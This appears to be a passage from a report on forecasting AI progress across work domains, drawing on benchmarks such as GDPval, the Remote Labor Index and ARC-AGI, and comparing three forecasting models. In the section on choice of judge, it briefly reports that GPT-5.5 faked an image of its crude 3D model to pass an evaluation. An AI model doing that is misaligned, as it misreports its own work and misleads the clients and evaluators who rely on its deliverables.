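These filters remove most of the obstacles Toner described, such as physical work and knowledge that is hard to put into a prompt. They also remove the dealings with other people that make Lee expect slow change in real workplaces. The study therefore largely leaves out the work at which AI is likely to improve most slowly. If AI barely improved at that work while success on the text tasks rose by ten points, the spread across all work would have grown, even though the study found a steady spread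 among the tasks it kept.

### GDPval: professional deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, including film editor, compliance officer and estate agent. The tasks involve files as well as text. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From the occupations in each sector that people do mostly on a computer, it chose those with the highest total wages.

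Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from an AI and a professional. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI's models improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5.

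The best models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale, but every model did badly in some other sectors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and presentations. The plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so this gap doesn't show that Claude was worse at writing than at formatting.

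GDPval's prompts also give models more context than most workplaces would. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

GPT-5.2 Pro had the best GDPval score as of February 2026, at 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). Later results are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks newer models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led that ranking in November 2026 with an Elo rating of 1,866, which implies it would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1,600. But the ratings compare models only with each other,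 so they don't show how often Opus would match a professional.

The rise from 48% to 74% doesn't show whether the occupations' scores moved closer together. Each occupation has only five of the 220 tasks, so a changed verdict on one task moves an occupation's score by 20 points. The tasks also cover only 44 occupations, while US wage statistics distinguish 831. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, but its results use only the original 220. GDPval resembles paid work, but Zhu found that economic benchmarks like it don't form a separate factor.

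### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 complete projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. On average, they took people 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost $633.

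An AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5%.

According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index*, 46% of the failures in the early tests involved poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and 36% involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too soon. About 15% involved inconsistent files, such as images of a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Most successes were in audio, logos and advertisements, report writing, and finding data.

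By July 2026, the top score had risen to 15.8%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable's first published score was 16.1%, based on the 218 projects it had finished when US export controls interrupted the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the score would have been 14.6% if Fable had failed all the remaining projects.

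Some of the improvement comes from a better set-up. Each model now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. Fable's budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

### The gap between the two benchmarks

Neither benchmark has enough data to show whether AI performance has become more or less even across its occupations, but comparing their best scores shows how performance has changed on two broad kinds of paid work.

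| | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% | 74% | No comparable score |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| Gap in points | 45 | 70 | |
| Gap in log-odds | 3.6 | 4.2 | |

The gap clearly widened in percentage points between October and February. In log-odds, the widening could be due to chance, because the Remote Labor Index scores represent only six and ten projects. AI performance on the freelance work then improved quickly. For the gap in log-odds to be as wide in July as in October, the best GDPval score would have had to reach about 87%. It is unknown whether it did, so the evidence suggests that the gap widened at first and may have narrowed since.

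The length of freelance projects may not fully explain why models do worse on them. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take people about two hours. The best model scored only 30% on them in February 2026, far below the top score on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. APEX-Agents puts the necessary files among many irrelevant ones, and its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models.

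The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at quicker jobs such as transcribing music. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that success changed little with task length, although GDPval scores do fall as tasks get longer.

The kind of output explains more of the difference in scores. A typical GDPval task is to produce a document or a spreadsheet, such as a price quote for a customer. One Remote Labor Index project required a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Evaluators had to be able to judge each project by looking or listening, so the index leans towards multimedia work, where models are weak, and leaves out work such as back-end programming, where they are stronger.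 Early tests also gave models only an hour per project and little of the right software. A score of 2.5% on the index therefore understated what the models could do, while 74% on GDPval would overstate how much of a professional's job they could take over.

The choice of judge can also change the measured level of performance. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with human evaluators about older models on average, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models well, so automatic grading is better for comparing models than for deciding whether they can do a job.

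### The weakest necessary task

AI's average performance across tasks can be a poor guide to whether it can do a whole job. Suppose two occupations each consist of five tasks that must all succeed, and success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on the others.

| | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each of the first four tasks | 95% | 70% |
| Success on the fifth task | 10% | 70% |
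| Average | 78% | 70% |
| Chance that all five succeed | 8% | 17% |

AI has a higher average success rate on the tasks in occupation A than on those in occupation B, but is only half as likely to complete the whole job. In occupation A, it succeeds 95% of the time on each of the first four tasks and 10% of the time on the fifth, which gives it an 8% chance of completing all five. Raising its success rate on each of the first four tasks to 99% would increase that chance to 10%, while raising its success rate on the fifth to 50% would increase it to 41%.

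The comparison reverses if an employer can give the fifth task to a person. AI would then complete all four remaining tasks 81% of the time in occupation A but 24% in occupation B. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change this way, with people keeping the tasks AI does badly.

When AI does a task quickly, checking its work can become the slowest step. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts needed about 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, but an expert who reviewed its work and redid the failures would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. By the same formula, the expert would be about 1.9 times as fast with a model that matched professionals 74% of the time, and about 3.6 times as fast with one that never failed.

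In other jobs, the task AI does worst is one that these benchmarks don't include. AI had its highest success rate on installation and repair tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study, but those tasks didn't include the physical repairs a mechanic also has to make.

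## What each view predicts for the slowest domains

A forecast for a weak domain needs a standard that AI has not yet met, such as succeeding at half of a fixed set of tasks, and a date for meeting it. People who think the size of a gap depends on the scale used to measure it can accept such forecasts, but their view doesn't imply a particular date. The view that one general ability lifts every domain implies a date, while the view that domains advance separately allows two forecasts, because a weak domain may be improving at its own slow rate or blocked by an obstacle.

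### Three forecasting models

Let Lᵢ(t) be the log-odds of success in domain i at time t, so that a success rate of 50% is 0 and one of 12% is about −2. The common-ability model uses the same equation as the Epoch Capabilities Index:

Lᵢ(t) = αᵢ(C(t) − Dᵢ)

Each domain's difficulty Dᵢ and slope αᵢ stay fixed, so once researchers have estimated them from past scores, they only have to forecast general ability C. Mertens and colleagues similarly extend one trend to written tasks of every length in their 2030 projection.

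In the separate-speeds model, general ability supplies only part of a domain's progress:

Lᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(0) + (wᵢv + sᵢ)t

Here v is how fast general ability rises, wᵢ is how much of that rise carries over to domain i, and sᵢ is the progress from that domain's own data and training.

In the obstacle model, general ability helps only up to a limit, Bᵢ, until someone removes the obstacle at time Tᵢ:

Lᵢ(t) = min(αᵢ(C(t) − Dᵢ), Bᵢ) before Tᵢ

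Lᵢ(t) = αᵢ(C(t) − Dᵢ) from Tᵢ onwards

Prunty and colleagues illustrate such a limit with a person who has excellent spatial reasoning but can't drive because they lack the memory that stores learned movements.

### One past and three futures

Suppose general ability was 0 at the end of 2024, 1 at the end of 2025 and 2 at the end of 2026. Over the same period, AI's success rate at organising events rose from 5% to 8% to 12%, or from −3 to −2.5 to −2 in log-odds. (All these numbers are invented.)

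The common-ability model fits this record exactly with a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 6. The separate-speeds model fits it exactly if general ability contributes 0.1 a year and the domain's own progress contributes 0.4. The obstacle model fits it exactly with the same slope and difficulty as the common-ability model and a limit of 20% on the success rate, which AI has not reached yet. The table shows when AI would succeed at half of the events under each model, assuming the obstacle disappears at the end of 2032.

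| Model | General ability keeps rising by 1 a year | It rises by 2 a year from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Common ability | End of 2030 | End of 2028 |
| Separate speeds | End of 2030 | Spring 2030 |
| Obstacle | End of 2032 | End of 2032 |

While general ability rises steadily, the common-ability and separate-speeds models predict the same straight line for the slowest domains, so no amount of past data can tell them apart. If general ability speeds up, the slowest domains get all of the acceleration under the common-ability model but only a fifth of it under the separate-speeds model. Past data also can't reveal a limit that AI has not yet reached.

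The obstacle model predicts a later date but a bigger jump. If general ability rises by 2 a year, the success rate stays at 20% from the middle of 2027 until the obstacle disappears, then jumps to 98%.

Nobody knows when that will be. If an obstacle disappears at random, after four years on average, there is a 10% chance that the wait will be under five months and a 10% chance that it will be over nine years. A forecaster who believes there is an obstacle should therefore give a wide range of dates.

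### An index with four abilities

Ho and colleagues suggested extending their single-ability method to several dimensions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did so in its four-axis index, with projections that start from September 2026. It gives each model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and uses what psychologists call a multidimensional item response model:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(Σₖ aₖθₖ − d)

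For each benchmark, c is the score from guessing, d is the difficulty, and the loadings aₖ show how much each ability counts. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely.

It also treated people as test-takers, grouped into nine tiers that include average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, top performers, committees and two groups of high-school students.

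| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in September 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual physics) | Around a skilled generalist | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Just reaching a skilled generalist | Above a committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier | Already there |
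| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because recent models haven't taken these tests | None |

The lab projected each ability separately by extending that ability's trend over the past year and a half. These forecasts therefore take the separate-speeds view, in which a lead in science does not bring forward the predicted date for puzzles.

The equation lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and draws on two abilities, each with a loading of 1. Ignoring guessing, a model with abilities of 4 and 0 scores 88%, the same as a model with abilities of 2 and 2. If the benchmark instead required both abilities at once, each with a difficulty of 1, the first model would score 26% and the second 53%.

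The lab tried a version of this stricter rule, which is closer to the obstacle model, but its calculations did not converge. A compromise between the two rules worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. These results are only weak evidence against the obstacle model because the data are sparse, with about six scores for the average test-taker.

The lab also had to add two assumptions to get a consistent set of four abilities from its calculations. The first ranks the human tiers, so that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. The second nudges each new model's estimated abilities above its predecessor's, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. Both are reasonable, but the second means that the estimates for recent models with few scores partly reflect the progress the lab assumed.

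Even then, four of the ten runs fit the scores equally well but placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, the tiers for agentic work are on average 2.7 units lower, so AI will soon have passed all of them. As in the invented example, the same scores are consistent with several dates for when AI passes the human tiers.

The agentic projection is the less reliable of the two because its human tiers depend on a handful of measurements. The lab's 95% ranges also extend years past its central dates, in some cases to about 2035. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, the lab's earlier one-ability version, explains that "expert level" means only matching experts' accuracy on particular closed-ended tests.

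### Abstract puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids, offer the clearest record of a weak domain that caught up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

Extending the old trend in log-odds would have predicted this years too late. If GPT-3, which scored zero, had a true success rate of 0.1%, the trend would have reached 75.7% in 2028, and if its true rate was 0.5%, in 2031. Human forecasters did slightly better. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, from only four people, was July 2026 for a score of 85%. *When will AI pass Chollet's ARC?* (2024) put the middle half of the range between mid-2025 and early 2028.

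ARC Prize argues that earlier models could apply patterns they had learned but couldn't combine them into something new, and that making GPT-4 bigger would not have fixed this. It attributes the leap to o3 overcoming this limit by searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that worked.

The common-ability model can also explain a leap, because a steep S-shaped curve stays near zero for years and then rises quickly. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Scores in other domains rose at the same time, with the best FrontierMath score going from 2% to about 24%. If o3 removed an obstacle, that obstacle had limited reasoning in general and had affected puzzles the most.

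The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the testing software, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

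Later results with other models show the same thing. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a better system around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

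In these cases the AI's score rose sharply while its general ability stayed the same, which the common-ability model can't explain. But the underlying AI models also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up, without the extra memory.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, fits the idea of a single obstacle less well. The winning score in its annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25% in December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) is a leading entrant's account of how it reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, another agent revised their answers, and a series of engineering tricks made a large model fit on limited hardware.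 Frieder credits the combination rather than any one part. A domain can therefore start to progress quickly through many small improvements, which looks more like a rise in its own speed, sᵢ, than the end of a stall.

### Computer use

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would do on several benchmarks by the end of that year. Most were early in their careers in AI and expected rapid progress. The table shows four of the benchmarks. The starting scores include o3's results where it had them. The percentages come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the gains in log-odds are calculated from them.

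| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Computer use, the clearest weak spot of the four, improved more than forecasters expected, and coding improved less. Faulty questions may have limited coding's gain, but even if 7% of the tasks were impossible, the gain would be only 0.7. A forecaster who assumed computer use would stay a fixed distance behind coding would have been too pessimistic.

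The outcome wasn't very surprising, since 86% of the forecasters who gave an 80% range for OSWorld included the true value in it. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of the tasks in July, so part of the gain may come from those changes.

The forecasters' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Pessimists thought OSWorld depended on understanding images, which language models did poorly. Optimists expected ordinary engineering work to remove any obstacles. Epoch AI thinks the pessimists overstated their case, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen's graphics. The pessimists were right that models were weak at understanding images, but they hadn't checked whether the tasks required it.

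### Parties, weddings and theorems

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover some domains that benchmarks miss. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during the year. For benchmarks in the index that were far from saturated, Cotra forecast the scores implied by an index score of 169, which applies the common-ability model.

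For each of five other kinds of work, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of managing one task by December and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. *Hurtling through 2026*, from Planned Obsolescence (2026), scores these forecasts as of 13 August.

Mathematics was well ahead. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it was doubtful whether it could write up the results well enough for a top journal. Games were a little ahead, and a Claude model had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Video and logistics were roughly on track. In logistics, it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100.

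Logistics did not beat its forecast, though it should have if a faster rise in general ability had caused the surprise in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 on the general index is also about what steady growth would have produced by September. Most of the surprise therefore seems to have come from progress specific to mathematics, which the separate-speeds model allows.

This is only a rough test, because two tasks can't measure progress in logistics and a successful AI-run party might go unreported. Cotra also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favours AI, and left much of the scoring to AI models.

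### What a lead in coding and mathematics forecasts

Under the common-ability model, a coding score is evidence about every domain because it helps estimate the single ability that underlies performance in all of them. Software time horizons that double every few months would therefore also bring forward the predicted date for AI to handle event planning.

Under the separate-speeds model, a forecaster also needs to know why coding sped up. Suppose coding accelerates only because developers have bought more practice problems for it. General ability still rises by 1 a year, and the forecast for event planning stays at the end of 2030. A chart of coding progress looks the same whether or not the cause is general, so it can't show which column of the earlier table applies. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found coding horizons growing at 1.04 times the pace its corrected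 model predicted, but even a perfect coding forecast wouldn't show whether the cause was general.

There is some evidence that a model's scores on some benchmarks help predict its scores on others. Zhu found that a model's average score on other tests explained 77% of the variation in its scores on tests of paid work, while its release date and size explained 46%. But this result is about which of today's models will do better on a test, and most of those tests involve text, code or tools. It is weak evidence about when AI will reach a given standard in a domain that is far behind.

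Back-tests of formal forecasting methods have the same limit. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested its methods on six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, then used the best one to forecast coding, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. All of these areas are close to what language models already do well.

Under the obstacle model, a lead in other domains doesn't help predict when a stalled domain will improve, but it does help predict how far. Sol's mathematical skill did not predict its first scores on the puzzle games. Once models could remember what they had tried, they could apply their other skills. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and invented a compact notation to track them, and Frieder's agents turned visual puzzles into programming problems. A model that codes well may therefore catch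 up quickly in any domain it can convert into code, but there are fewer chances to do this in a domain such as patient care.

### Warning signs

Under the common-ability model, someone who needs notice before AI becomes capable in a weak domain would watch a general capability index. If the index accelerates, progress in the weak domain should accelerate too, in proportion to that domain's slope. If the domain keeps its old pace instead, the model is probably wrong for that domain.

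Under the separate-speeds model, forecasting a domain requires repeated measurements in that domain, on tests hard enough to leave room for improvement. Signs that a domain is about to speed up include developers paying for expert data, building practice environments, or reporting a new benchmark with each model release. This attention shows effort but doesn't guarantee results. Forecasters who noticed it for SWE-Bench Verified still overestimated progress on that benchmark.

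Under the obstacle model, scores in the domain can be falsely reassuring, because they stay flat until the obstacle is removed. It is more useful to test the same AI system with and without an aid, such as memory. A large difference shows that the ability is already there. It also helps to check whether a simpler system can do the task. Years before o3, programs that searched through possible rules by brute force could solve up to half of the ARC puzzles, so machines could clearly solve those puzzles even though language models couldn't.

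Tests can also target the suspected obstacle directly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience, and reported that AI struggles to do so. If that weakness holds AI back in jobs that people learn by doing, a sudden rise in EBR-bench scores would give earlier warning than any change in AI's performance at those jobs.
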